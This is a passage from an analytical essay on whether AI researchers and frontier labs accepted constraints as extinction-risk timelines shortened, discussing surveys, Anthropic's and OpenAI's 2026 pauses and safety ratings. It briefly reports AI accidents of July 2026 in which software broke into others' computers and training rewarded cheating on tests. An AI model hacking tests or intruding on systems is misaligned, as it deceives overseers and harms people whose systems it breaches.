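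The share of research devoted to safety is a better measure of what academics do. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research, although the number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The count includes topics such as robustness and fairness, so research on extinction must be a smaller share. The count also ends just as timelines began to shorten quickly, so we can't tell from it whether academics changed direction afterwards.

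Individual researchers can change their work without an accident to prompt them. A few of Vael Gates's interviewees said they did so after a single conversation in 2022. Nobody seems to have repeated the interviews since 2023. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only about a third of respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly. The available evidence suggests that most academics changed their estimates of when the risk would arrive more than they changed their work.

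### Which prediction fits best

Accidents best explain the laboratories' restrictions. When expected timelines to advanced AI shortened a great deal in 2023, no frontier laboratory announced that it was pausing training because of the risk, but two did within weeks of the accidents of July 2026. They stopped hacking tests, tool use and training tasks that rewarded cheating, all of which matched what had gone wrong. A general fear of extinction would have given them no particular reason to choose those activities.

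But any company would have done much of this after its software had broken into someone else's computers. The pauses were a response to existential risk only to the extent that the companies saw the accidents as early signs of losing control, and their reasons seem to have been mixed. OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models had to stay ahead of their capabilities, but it was also repairing an embarrassing security failure.

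Competition and the other reasons for continuing explain why the work resumed so soon and why Anthropic dropped its pledge. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Institute organised the pause letter, so it is not neutral, but Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, also says the company has no plan for superintelligence.

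As the risk came to seem nearer, the clearest change was in what people said and asked for. Some also acted differently, including Bengio, Coxon and, in November, Anthropic. These cases are too few to suggest that the risk's apparent distance was what had kept most researchers from accepting constraint, though they are too many to dismiss that explanation as a mere excuse. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. If it does so while a rival is pulling ahead, and without another accident forcing it to, that will be better evidence of constraint than any of the pauses of 2026.
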